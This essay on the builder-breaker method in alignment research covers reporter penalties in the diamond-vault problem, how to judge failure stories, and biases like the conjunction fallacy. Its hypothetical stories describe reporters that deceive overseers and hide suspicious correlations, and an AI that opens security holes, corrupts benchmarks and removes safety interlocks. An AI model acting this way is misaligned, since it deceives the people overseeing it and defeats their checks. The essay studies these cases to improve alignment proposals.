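The length penalty starts to select the wrong reporter at about 355 cells, and the time penalty at about 4,070. Between those sizes, the builder could still get the honest reporter by penalizing time heavily enough. At 10,000 cells, the simulator is both shorter and faster than the honest reporter, so no positive weighting of the two penalties selects the honest one. An engineer who knew that real objects had about 1,000 cells might reasonably choose the time penalty. In the game, the breaker chooses *n*, and the builder has to show that large values are implausible or find another penalty.

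The builder has one possible way to save the time penalty. The simulator's running time grows slowly here only because the human inference problems stay fairly easy. If the training questions made it grow as 5,000 + 3*n* instead, the translator would be faster at every size. The builder would need questions that are hard to answer by human reasoning but easy for a reporter that can reuse the predictor's work. Hard questions alone aren't enough, because some, such as those about an encrypted message, might stump both reporters and give neither an advantage. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever set of questions would work, and they found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

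### Reading the predictor too late

The builder's next penalty depends on which parts of the predictor a reporter reads. The predicted video comes at the end of the predictor's computation, and it is suspicious if a reporter needs it to locate the diamond. So the builder penalizes each reporter for all the computation needed to produce whatever it reads, as well as for its own computation. Penalizing the reporter's own computation stops it from avoiding the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the rest of the work itself.

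Suppose a robber steals the diamond at minute 5 and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen tears at minute 20. If the predictor works through events in order, the direct translator can answer "the diamond is gone" once the predictor reaches minute 5. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor reaches minute 20, because its answer depends on whether a person watching the video would notice the theft.

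In the breaker's counterexample, the robber tampers with the camera at minute 2 and will steal the diamond at minute 5 only if nobody can detect it. At minute 2, it is unclear whether there will be a theft, but people watching will clearly believe the diamond is safe either way. A bad reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds a good argument that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is safe. It then reports at minute 2 that the diamond is safe, before the direct translator can answer. The reporter can learn this shortcut in training if it ever saves time on the training data.

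### Two more penalties

A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give nonsense in a different predictor. The human simulator reads only the videos and actions, so it works with many predictors. The builder therefore penalizes reporters that work with many predictors.

The breaker replies with a human simulator that has memorized what its own predictor looks like and deliberately gives nonsense answers when given any other. Memorizing a large predictor would normally make the reporter long, but an enormous predictor can have a short description, for example if it applies the same physical laws to every atom. This counterexample isn't conclusive either, because a good predictor also has to describe the starting state of the world, including people, and that may take a great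 deal of information. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this saves the strategy but consider the question open.

The last penalty compares a reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose the SmartVault normally has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond only looks safe. Some plans also have a harmless-looking feature, such as reading the same memory location repeatedly, that raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor models this effect, but people don't know about it. For these plans, the predictor predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time.

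The human simulator has no basis for rating tampering as more likely than a successful defence, so it reports each about 25% of the time and almost never reports both together. Independent reports would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a successful defence 1% of the time, and both about 0.5% of the time, as expected for independent events. Penalising the simulator's strange negative correlation would therefore favour the translator.

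The breaker's new reporter starts with the human simulator's answers, computes which correlations would look suspicious, and adjusts the answers to hide them. To do this, it must identify where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the full predictor many times. The breaker suggests that a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the human net has size *N* and the predictor has size 10¹² × *N*, a model of size 2*N* might reveal the errors with a tiny fraction of the computation.

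Christiano and colleagues call their argument against this penalty far from watertight, and think some consistency check might give honesty a large advantage. The breaker's case has weakened over the game. The human simulator fits the baseline's training data as well as the honest reporter does, but this last counterexample works only if a convenient intermediate model exists.

### Supplying detail on demand

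In these rounds, the builder never says exactly how to train the AI assistants, and the breaker never writes out the predictor's Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues allow this as long as the players could supply the details if needed, much as mathematicians leave a proof informal when they expect that someone could formalize it. If a breaker tries to make a counterexample precise and can't, Christiano and colleagues take this as a sign of trusting intuition too far.

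A vague proposal lets the breaker attack many methods at once. A round usually starts with a broad idea, such as labelling only the cases people are confident about, and the breaker first looks for a single counterexample that works against every strategy based on it, so the counterexample can use only features those strategies share. The one against complexity penalties, for example, relies only on the fact that honest translation can become more complex than simulating a person. It therefore also applies to weight decay, which discourages large values in the network, and to early stopping, which ends training before the network fits the data too closely. The counterexample to AI-assisted science already assumes honest and capable assistants, so the builder can't answer it by proposing a better way to train them.

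If the breaker can't defeat the whole class, the builder has to fill in more of the proposal. The builder can also demand detail from the breaker. For instance, the builder may object that a Bayes net leaves out some important feature of human learning, and the breaker must then find a test case that includes it.

*My research methodology* shows how a breaker might develop the story in which an AI trained on human feedback deceives its raters. The AI could change configuration files to create a security hole that people don't understand, then send a harmless-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. Perhaps its developers wanted it to design a computing cluster, and it corrupts the benchmarks they use to judge the design. Each added detail gives the builder another chance to find a contradiction. Some parts of a story can be exact. For example, if the predictor reasons by deduction,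 Christiano can specify its formal language and the order in which it searches for proofs.

Christiano and colleagues very rarely need full precision before they feel they know who will win. This keeps the game fast, but it also makes most results depend on the players' confidence that they could fill in the details. They go furthest in the Game of Life example, where they give pseudocode for both reporters. Even there, they assume rather than show that people's observations become coarser as objects get larger, which keeps the human simulator fast. They conclude only that the direct translator *might* be longer and slower. This is enough to defeat a proposal, provided the builder accepts those assumptions as plausible.

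## Deciding whether a failure story is plausible

When a builder calls a breaker's scenario implausible, no referee settles the dispute, so the players need a test they can both apply. Christiano mainly looks for contradictions. In *My research methodology*, he accepts the story in which an AI deceives its human raters because he sees nothing in it that contradicts what he knows about the world. He thinks this failure is pretty likely eventually but far from certain, and he would have to take the story seriously even if he thought it unlikely.

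### Adding detail until something breaks

A vague story can hide a contradiction, so Christiano adds detail to see whether the story still makes sense. In the essay's comments, he told Rohin Shah, who summarized alignment research in a newsletter, that a story is plausible exactly when there is a plausible way to fill in all the details. This sounds circular, but he described a fairly definite routine for checking it:

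1. Start with the trivial story that the algorithm didn't work and then something bad happened.
2. Say what kind of model training produced. It has to do well in training and still cause a disaster later.
3. Try to refute this by finding another model that does even better on the training data, or that training would find more readily.
4. If that fails, add more detail. If the details contradict each other or something known, go back and try different ones.
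5. Stop when it seems clear that somebody could fill in the rest.

The last step takes judgment. A neural network may have a billion parameters, and Christiano can't specify them one by one, so he adds detail a limited number of times before admitting that the story seems plausible enough. Sometimes he can substitute a general argument for the missing details, for instance that a big enough model could certainly compute some quantity, and sometimes he is just fairly convinced without one.

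A failure story is plausible if some complete set of details is consistent with both the story's outline and everything the players know about the world. The breaker needs only one such set, while the builder has to show that every set leads to a contradiction. Since nobody can write out a complete set of details, players usually accept a story because the first few details they filled in led to no contradiction.

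Shah asked how Christiano decides that a story is compelling enough to send him back to looking for algorithms. Christiano answered that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible", and called this a pretty low bar. The builder therefore has to show that a story is implausible in order to dismiss it.

The builder can still reject a story that works only because the model in it is too weak. Christiano doesn't need to align models that can't speak a natural language or roughly understand what people want. But the builder can't reject a story just because it is strange. Christiano finds it extremely difficult to tell completely concrete and realistic stories, so he expects them to feel stranger as he adds detail.

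### A story withdrawn and repaired

In his strangest example, Christiano applies the test to a failure story for imitative generalization, the method that searches for a model of the world that people can use to make good predictions. Suppose the best model describes the world atom by atom. It predicts what people will do by simulating their atoms, and it reads the training video from the simulated computer that stores it, so it never has to learn which atoms make up a diamond.

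Someone could add that information, but the search would throw it out again. A simple version of the search gives each model the score

log₂ P(data | model) + log₂ P(model),

where the first term measures how well the model predicts the video and the second how probable people find the model. Suppose, with an invented number, that people give a statement about which atoms make up the diamond a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Adding the statement lowers the second term by about 10 bits. The first term stays the same, because the model could already predict the video without it. The model that wins the search lets people predict the video but doesn't tell them whether the diamond is safe.

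Christiano soon found that this story contradicts itself, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world it has to simulate, and no computer can run a detailed low-level simulation of a world that includes itself. He withdrew the story, but then found a version that avoids the contradiction. The AI must reason about some parts of the world in a rougher, high-level way, but its model could still be lower-level than anything people are used to, or simpler than theirs but alien. People would then have the same trouble finding the diamond in it. Christiano concluded that this version could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization. He and his colleagues later used a closely related problem, ontology mismatch, against the same method.

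The repair seems fair to me as far as the main problem goes, since the failure depended on the best predictive model not containing human concepts, not on it simulating every atom. But the repaired story, "alien but simpler", is less specific and gives a builder much less to work with. Christiano could find the contradiction in the first version because it specified exactly how the AI predicts people's behaviour.

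Another commenter asked why people would go on to use the model to choose plans. People would surely notice that they couldn't learn from the model about the things they care about, and they could send the AI back to search for a better one. If they did, the story would no longer end in egregious misalignment. The breaker could perhaps still argue that the search would never find a usable model at a competitive cost, but that is a different failure and needs separate support.

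### Ruling a story out by assumption

The builder can also answer a failure story by assuming that the world doesn't work that way. Christiano allows strange stories until they contradict a clear assumption about reality that an alignment method might rely on. He then wants researchers to say exactly what the assumption is and why it excuses the failure. Unlike a contradiction within the story, an assumption may turn out to be false, so it only sets the story aside.

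His example is the assumption in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would give them about as much flexible influence. A breaker might concede that a proposal produces an aligned AI as capable as its unaligned rivals, but argue that the rivals will control the future because some strategies work only for them. A builder who has adopted the assumption can discard this story.

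Wei Dai pointed out that the assumption covers only influence, whereas Christiano sometimes used the name as if it also guaranteed an acceptable outcome. If it covers only influence, the builder still has to deal with a story in which people keep their share of influence and use it badly.

Dai also thought successful strategy-stealing shouldn't be a default assumption without a detailed account of how people and their AIs would do it. An AI that defers to its user may also defer to the user's mistakes, and the user may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that he meant broader instructions, such as acquiring flexible influence that the user can direct later. He also worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. A builder who relies on the strategy-stealing assumption may therefore have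 to answer failure stories about the assumption itself.

One commenter on *My research methodology* thought alignment researchers were much too reluctant to rule out failure stories by making assumptions about an AI's surroundings. The commenter partly blamed machine learning, where researchers usually assume nothing about the function an algorithm has to learn. Researchers who treat an AI's surroundings the same way can't even assume that a powerful oversight body will help keep the AI aligned.

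The commenter had designed an agent with three safety interlocks, which make it easier for people to stay in control. The agent might still carry out a plan that removes the interlocks if its predictor wrongly forecast that the plan would leave them intact and produce more paperclips than any other. The commenter proposed to assume that this error is very unlikely, and to support the assumption with simulations and real experiments. Engineers could check this for a particular system, which no one can do for the strategy-stealing assumption. However, a low error rate wouldn't satisfy a breaker looking for the worst case.

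### The charge that a breaker can always continue

These rules leave the builder-breaker method open to a serious charge, which runs as follows:

1. Nobody has written down what makes a story plausible, so the players' own sense of it decides.
2. A story stands until the builder refutes it.
3. A builder who adds detail to a proposal gives the breaker more to attack, while a breaker whose story fails can change a few details and try again.
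4. A determined breaker can therefore always continue, and a rejected proposal may only show that the breaker hadn't given up.

In a review of *My research methodology*, Ben Pace wrote that the standards for a "plausible failure story", a "sufficiently precise algorithm" and a "sufficiently doomed" one are all judgment calls. Pace had earlier chosen the post for promotion on the forum LessWrong, and in the review he called it his favourite of Christiano's posts. He also wasn't sure he agreed with the early step of using AI assistants to help human raters, because it might already assume a way to align the assistants.

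Shah used iterated amplification as an example when he asked when to switch back to designing algorithms. In iterated amplification, people supervise an AI with the help of AI assistants that take on parts of the task. Early on, people had asked how this could teach an AI to translate between two languages if the supervisors knew only one. Shah thought Christiano's later objection was mostly a clearer and more general version of that question, and he asked what had changed.

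The earliest discussion of the translation example that Christiano remembered was at a workshop in about 2016. Until mid-2017 he still thought it plausible that something like iterated amplification would work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamental new ingredients. Even in 2021 he didn't think anyone had written up a very clean argument that the approach couldn't work. Part of the delay came from his move to applied work in 2016. He also said that iterated amplification had probably never been free of failure stories. A low bar for plausibility can't explain why a known objection became decisive when it did, so Christiano must also have been judging how likely it was that somebody could fix the problem.

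Shah then offered a story that seems to fit any algorithm. The algorithm's designers fail to consider some circumstance. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in this one, and then the circumstance arises. Shah thought this story met Christiano's bar because nobody can consider every circumstance. Christiano replied that this was basically where he starts, and that he would then ask what about the rule of thumb and the circumstance leads the AI to kill people.

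This is a good reply to the all-purpose story, since "something will go wrong" doesn't help anyone improve a proposal. But Christiano agreed that deciding how much more to ask for takes discretion, and Shah said he couldn't yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions about it. Shah added that this was mostly a comment about his own abilities, and that he was a big fan of having a concrete algorithm in mind. His difficulty still matters for the stopping rule, because if an experienced researcher can't tell which stories count, an outsider has little chance of checking a verdict.

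A commenter called Ofer gave another general story, about every competitive scheme that uses helper models. Suppose no available model is both useful enough to make the scheme competitive and simple enough for people to trust without help from other models. Then at some point the developers have to train a helper that may be egregiously misaligned, with nothing to check it. Ofer compared this to evolution, which doesn't seem to have produced any creature between the first mammals and humans that met both conditions. This story is more specific than Shah's because it identifies the step where the scheme fails. But it doesn't describe the helper or what it does, so Christiano could reasonably ask for more detail. The evolutionary comparison is weak support, as Ofer partly anticipated, because evolution wasn't selecting for such a creature.

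In the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the researcher Alex Turner made a related complaint about the third premise. He thought the game encourages researchers to keep assuming speculative dangers until they are exploring only a tiny, contorted part of the solution space. Suppose developers take a network trained to imitate people and reward it for approaching diamonds. A breaker can say that the network may learn to care about the reward process instead of diamonds. Turner conjectured that the network wouldn't at first have a detailed model of its own training, so early rewards might lead it to care about diamonds before it could come to care about the reward process. He wanted researchers to ask which training settings would make this true, and to run experiments, before they abandoned the simple method for a complicated one.

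Demski replied that the builder can make this kind of argument, and that a counterexample should lower a researcher's estimate of an approach without permanently ruling it out. He suspected that Turner had noticed a tendency to treat counterexamples as conclusive. Christiano's low bar encourages this tendency, though the rules don't require it. A builder with a promising but unproven conjecture loses the round, even if an experiment could soon show that the conjecture is true.

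### Who should have to prove what

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a harsher version of the charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, not against ARC or its method. They argue that a theory is functionally unfalsifiable if it predicts the behaviour of future superintelligent AI but makes no testable predictions about earlier systems.

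Barnett and colleagues illustrate this with a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone. They say the poisoning hypothesis is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. By Christiano's test, though, the poisoning story is plausible, because nothing in it contradicts anything people know.

Each standard suits a different decision. Someone deciding whether to accuse the coworker needs evidence, while someone designing a food-safety rule that must work even against poisoners has to consider the plot without evidence. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* reports a similar distinction, made by Mary Phuong, between when people should *believe* that things will go badly and when they should *work on* the cases where things do. A counterexample in the builder-breaker game shows that a case is worth working on.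 A company or regulator using it to decide whether a real system is too dangerous to release would also have to ask how likely the failure is.

Readers can mistake a breaker's objection for a prediction. In his essay, Demski says he could easily forgive someone who read a lot of alignment research and concluded that the researchers confidently expect AI trained by rewards to "wirehead", meaning to seize control of its own reward signal. But a breaker who objects to one plan because the AI might wirehead would also object to a plan that depended on wireheading, because the AI might not do it. These objections are consistent because each only points out that the plan rests on something the builder hasn't established.

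A commenter on the cookies essay replied that logical arguments count as evidence too. If someone can construct a strategy by which an AI would deceive its trainers, the commenter argued, that is reason enough to worry about future models, even if current ones can't carry it out. The commenter has a point, but other people need to be able to check the argument's premises. A breaker gives them something to check by describing a particular model and the circumstances in which it fails.

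### How far the replies go

Christiano's withdrawal of the physics story shows that builders can win an argument about plausibility, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because a repaired version soon replaced the story. Christiano and colleagues likewise replaced a bad reporter that needed too much computation with one that makes the best inference it can. In both cases, the contradiction removed an unrealistic extreme and left the underlying problem. We would expect this if the problem were real, but also if the breaker simply refused to give up the objection, so the players have to check whether the new version explains the failure as well as the old one did.

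Another reply comes from early cryptography, which Christiano cites as a precedent for working informally. Researchers worked with intuitive notions of "cheating" and "learning" before they had a definition of zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more. He admits that most of theoretical computer science moves past this stage quickly. He suggests that this is partly a matter of taste, since the field has become less willing to do work that is hard to formalize. He also suggests that few people have yet tried his approach to alignment.

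The comparison with cryptography shows that an informal standard can be a reasonable place to start. It gives less reassurance about how alignment research will develop, because cryptographers were eventually able to define what it means to learn something about a secret, while alignment researchers can so far only hope to find a similarly precise problem. Christiano feels that they are groping towards one.

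The charge is therefore correct that the standard is unwritten and that the builder carries the burden. But the claim that a breaker can *always* continue is too strong, because it depends on there always being another story that fits the details. The rules give an outsider no way to tell a breaker with a real objection from one who is merely persistent.

### Keeping a review from becoming open-ended

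The disputes above suggest some warning signs:

- The breaker's objection would apply equally to every proposal, and the breaker can't say what the model learned or how it causes harm.
- The story comes back after each contradiction with less detail than before.
- The breaker keeps answering "no" when asked whether people could discover some fact, and nothing the builder could say would count against the answer.
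- Objections stay as vague as they were at the start, although the proposal has become much more precise.

The last sign comes from Demski's description of a healthy game, which starts with informal plans and objections and ends with formal ones. He considers a fiddly technical objection good news, because a breaker who saw a more basic flaw should have raised it first.

The most direct remedy is to agree on the allowed assumptions before the review starts. Shlegeris gives an example from relaxed adversarial training, a proposed method for making models safe in situations too rare or difficult to reproduce in training. Researchers developing it assume they have no tools for interpreting a model's internal workings. They don't expect this to be true, but they want a method that would work without such tools. A similar list for a builder-breaker review could say what the builder may rely on,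 such as strategy-stealing in its narrow form, and what the breaker may suppose about the predictor. A failure story that contradicts the listed assumptions would then not count, even if the breaker found it convincing.

A fixed list could also exclude the failure that matters most, so reviewers would need a way to change it. They could let the breaker openly challenge an assumption and record any resulting failure as an argument against it. This would stop either side from quietly changing the standard mid-round. The breaker could also write down the story's important details before the builder replies, so everyone can see whether a repair adds anything or only makes the story vaguer.

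If the players disagree about how likely a story is, they can drop the worst-case standard for that part of the review and argue about probabilities. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a builder who considers a counterexample improbable has to state the assumption that makes it so. The breaker then asks whether the counterexample makes that assumption too doubtful to rely on, counting any similar ones that it brings to mind. Suppose there are 100 independent stories, each with a 0.1% chance of coming true. The chance that at least one does is

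1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%,

so a builder can't dismiss them all just because each is unlikely. These numbers are invented, and real failure stories would rarely be independent, but a builder and a breaker can at least argue about figures like these.

Demski also suggests counting how many confident assumptions could fail without ruining the case for safety. Suppose a builder has three assumptions, A, B and C, and three arguments, one resting on A and B, one on A and C, and one on B and C. If any single assumption is false, one argument still works, so the safety margin is 1. A proposal with a single argument has a margin of 0, and a breaker who refutes any of its assumptions defeats it. Demski warns that people could easily inflate this number by accepting weak arguments, so a reviewer would still have to judge each argument separately.

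## Biases in judging detailed failure stories

Once a builder and a breaker argue about probabilities, someone has to judge how likely a failure story is. By then the breaker has usually added detail to show that the story is coherent. Each added detail could be false, so it can't make the story more likely, but psychologists have found that people often judge the more detailed version to be more likely.

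### Why a longer story can seem likelier

Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B),

because every case in which A and B both happen is a case in which B happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people readily break this rule, and called the error the conjunction fallacy.

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, 142 undergraduates read about Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Asked which was more probable, 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". The description fits a feminist much better than a bank teller, and the students seem to have judged each statement by how well it fitted Linda. When the second option was changed to "a bank teller whether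 or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of another group still rated the first as more probable.

Statistical training helped only when people could easily compare the two statements. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error when they rated the two statements directly. But when the statements were part of a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science ranked the conjunction above "bank teller". Medical expertise didn't prevent the error either. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors short cases, such as a woman with a blood clot in her lungs, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by likelihood. On average, 91% ranked an unlikely symptom together with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone.

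The experiment closest to a failure story took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the experiment, points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion.

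Forecasters who hadn't thought of an invasion could reasonably have raised their estimate after the longer statement mentioned it as a possible cause. But a suspension alone must be at least as likely as an invasion and a suspension together, so if 0.47% was right, the first group's estimate was less than a third of what it should have been. A failure story can likewise draw attention to a real danger that people had overlooked. They should then raise their estimate for the general failure to at least their estimate for the story.

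Some details have a stronger effect than others. In another experiment, students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by likelihood. They ranked "killed one of his employees" lower than "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police", even though the first includes killings for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act when it explains the act, seems fairly likely and doesn't come to mind immediately. A breaker who explains why an AI would tamper with a camera supplies such a motive.

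Details that clash make a story seem less likely. Participants correctly rated the statement that a man was bored by music and played jazz as a hobby as less likely than either half of it. Christiano expects his failure stories to feel stranger as he adds detail, so some of them may seem less likely to a listener than they are. Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to produce errors, and they warn that the results don't show how common such errors are in general. A reviewer therefore can't correct every detailed story by dividing its estimated probability by three.

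### Causes missing from the list

Engineers often organize failure stories in a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three had published in 1978, in which people saw a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other groups saw a tree with three of the six branches missing. They should have added the missing branches' share of failures to "all other problems", but they added only a small part of it.

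| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | Share "other" should have had | Share people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 47% | 14% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61% | 23% |
| Car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44% | 22% |

The correct shares come from the answers of similar people who saw the full tree. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, did only slightly better than the students. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

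Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate three possible explanations: that the missing causes don't come to mind, that the categories are ambiguous, and that people find the tree credible. Any of these could affect someone reading a list of failure stories. The reader may treat the list as nearly complete because they can't think of anything to add, or because an expert wrote it.

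Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events. In their theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s measures how much evidence for each description comes to mind. Breaking H into specific possibilities, which they call unpacking, tends to increase s(H). To take invented numbers, suppose "the AI deceives its owner" has a support of 2 and "it doesn't" has a support of 8, so the judged probability is 20%. If a breaker lists three ways to deceive the owner and their combined support is 3, the probability rises to 3/11, or about 27%. If the builder then unpacks the ways in which the AI could stay honest and raises their support to 12, it falls back to 20%. Nobody has learned anything about the AI itself.

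Unpacking a failure into several possible causes is different from adding detail to one story. The list covers at least as much as any one cause, so it can legitimately remind people of something they forgot. But it can also push estimates too high, as Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found in experiments with doctors and medical students (*Probability Judgment in Medicine*, 1995).

In one study, 59 hospital doctors estimated the probabilities of possible diagnoses for a young woman with abdominal pain. Those who saw two named diagnoses gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Others saw a longer list that also named three of the diagnoses "none of the above" had covered, and they gave those three and the remaining "none of the above" a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis was on both lists, and its average probability was 31% on the shorter list and 16% on the longer one.

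In another experiment, 52 expert physicians each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a man who had just had a heart attack: death in hospital, death later that year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, a total of 164%. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies reported in the medical literature. People in the fault-tree experiment gave too little weight to unnamed causes, while these physicians gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about. Reviewers who discuss a few failure stories at length could make both errors at once.

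Listing more possibilities can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described the same patient, who had a fever and headache, to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious possibilities, 32% did.

Events that come to mind easily also seem more common. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and asked others how many would have "n" as their sixth letter. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

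For the same reason, Slovic and colleagues think merely discussing a rare hazard can make it seem riskier, regardless of the evidence. They cite the public debate that followed when scientists working on recombinant DNA raised the remote possibility of contamination by newly created organisms. The most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. One episode is weak evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more likely, but a breaker who has spent months imagining one kind of deception should probably be careful when estimating how often it would happen.

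### Multiplying too many stages

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned against giving detailed stories either too much credit or too little. *Burdensome Details* (Yudkowsky, 2007) cites a 1981 experiment in which 68% of the subjects thought Ronald Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers *and* cut support to local governments than to support unwed mothers. According to a later summary, the essay advises that each added detail should feel as though it drives the claim's probability towards zero.

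The arithmetic supports this advice. Suppose a failure story has five details, and each has an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that the whole story is true is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%,

so a story made entirely of likely steps will probably not happen as told.

A builder could use the same arithmetic to make almost any danger look negligible. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky criticizes people who list many stages on the way to an outcome, assign each a middling probability and multiply them into a tiny number. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him about a 50% chance at each. Since 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%, Silver put Trump's chances at 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction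 markets put Trump's chances at about 75%.

Yudkowsky grants that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015, and objects to the way Silver reached it. He describes three mistakes that people make when they multiply stages, and a builder could make each of them with the five-detail story:

- **They forget that earlier stages change later ones.** If the first detail is 80% likely and its truth would make each of the other four 95% likely, the product is about 65%.
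- **They treat optional stages as necessary.** If the AI could cause the same harm without two of the five details, the failure requires only three, and 0.8³ is about 51%.
- **They avoid high probabilities.** If somebody cautiously lowers each estimate from 80% to 60%, the product falls from 33% to 8%.

The first mistake is hard to avoid even for people who know about it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of an estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. The estimate multiplied about 30 probabilities and gave only a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. The reader argued that if they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large, successful field. Almost every later step would then be more likely too, and nobody could easily have adjusted all the figures for that.

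Other readers objected to the word "fallacy" because it lets people dismiss an estimate without finding an error in it. One who had taken part in a forecasting tournament recalled that the best forecasters there used this method all the time. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* is more cautious than Yudkowsky's original post and calls the fallacy "purported". Multiplying is correct if each probability takes the earlier stages into account and every stage is necessary, so the critics have a point, and Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way seems too strong.

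Many unlikely stories can still add up to a substantial risk. With ten independent failure stories at 2% each, the chance that at least one comes true is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

This total depends heavily on how the stories are related. It would be only 2% if the ten stories could only come true together, and 20% if no two could both come true. It also depends on the estimate for each story. If vivid detail inflated each estimate by about as much as the forecasters' two estimates differed, the real figure might be 0.6% per story, and the total would be about 6%.

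Independence matters even more when a builder multiplies the failure rates of safeguards. If five safeguards each fail 10% of the time and are independent, all five will fail in only one of 100,000 cases. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, but the cables for its safety systems ran close together. Slovic and colleagues report that a single fire damaged all five cooling systems.

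### What a rule about possibility can ignore

Christiano's plausibility test is only about whether a story could be true. Extra detail helps with this test because it can expose a contradiction. It also makes the story less likely, but that doesn't matter under a worst-case rule. Tversky and Kahneman similarly accept scenarios as a way to show that an outcome is feasible, but think they can be highly misleading as the main way to estimate its probability.

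In practice, whether players judge a failure story possible can depend on how convincing it feels. They stop adding detail when they are fairly sure that someone could supply the rest, and clear motives and causes may make them confident too early. The simplest protection is to find the missing detail that would be hardest to supply and work it out before accepting the story.

Overconfidence can also distort the opposite judgment, that a story is too implausible to count. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more. Christiano wants any remaining failure story to be "obviously completely implausible", but feeling nearly certain that a story meets this standard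 is weak evidence that it does.

These biases matter most after the game, when a company or regulator uses a surviving story to estimate the risk from a real system. The story survived partly because its steps fit together, which can also make it seem more likely than it is. Failures that nobody described may get too little weight, as the missing branches did. The first error raises the estimate of total risk and the second lowers it, but they may not cancel out. A better estimate for the known story would still leave the number of undiscovered failures unknown.

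### Ways to reduce the errors

Tversky and Kahneman found that small changes to a question could prevent most conjunction errors. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. In the original version, 65% of students gave a higher figure for the second question. That share fell to 31% when students first estimated the percentage of men over 55, and to 25% when the questions asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group. When they made both changes, only 11% of students made the error.

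One possible reason is that "how many of 100" is harder to misread than "how probable". A reviewer could imagine 100 developers using the proposed method and estimate how many end up with an AI that deceives them, how many with one that tampers with its cameras, and how many with one that does both. If the third number is larger than either of the others, the estimates are inconsistent. But the same researchers had little success with the Linda problem, even when they offered students the correct argument, so counting cases may work less well for a story about an AI's character or motives.

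Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail and unpacking the alternatives to the one being discussed. A reviewer who has read two pages about how an AI could deceive its owner should therefore also read a specific account of how training could produce an honest one. The researchers think this may reduce overconfidence but say there is no simple way to eliminate the effect. Their experiments also suggest that asking about two complementary outcomes helps. Some medical students judged the chance that the heart patient would survive his hospital stay, and others judged the chance that he would die during it. Their average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%.

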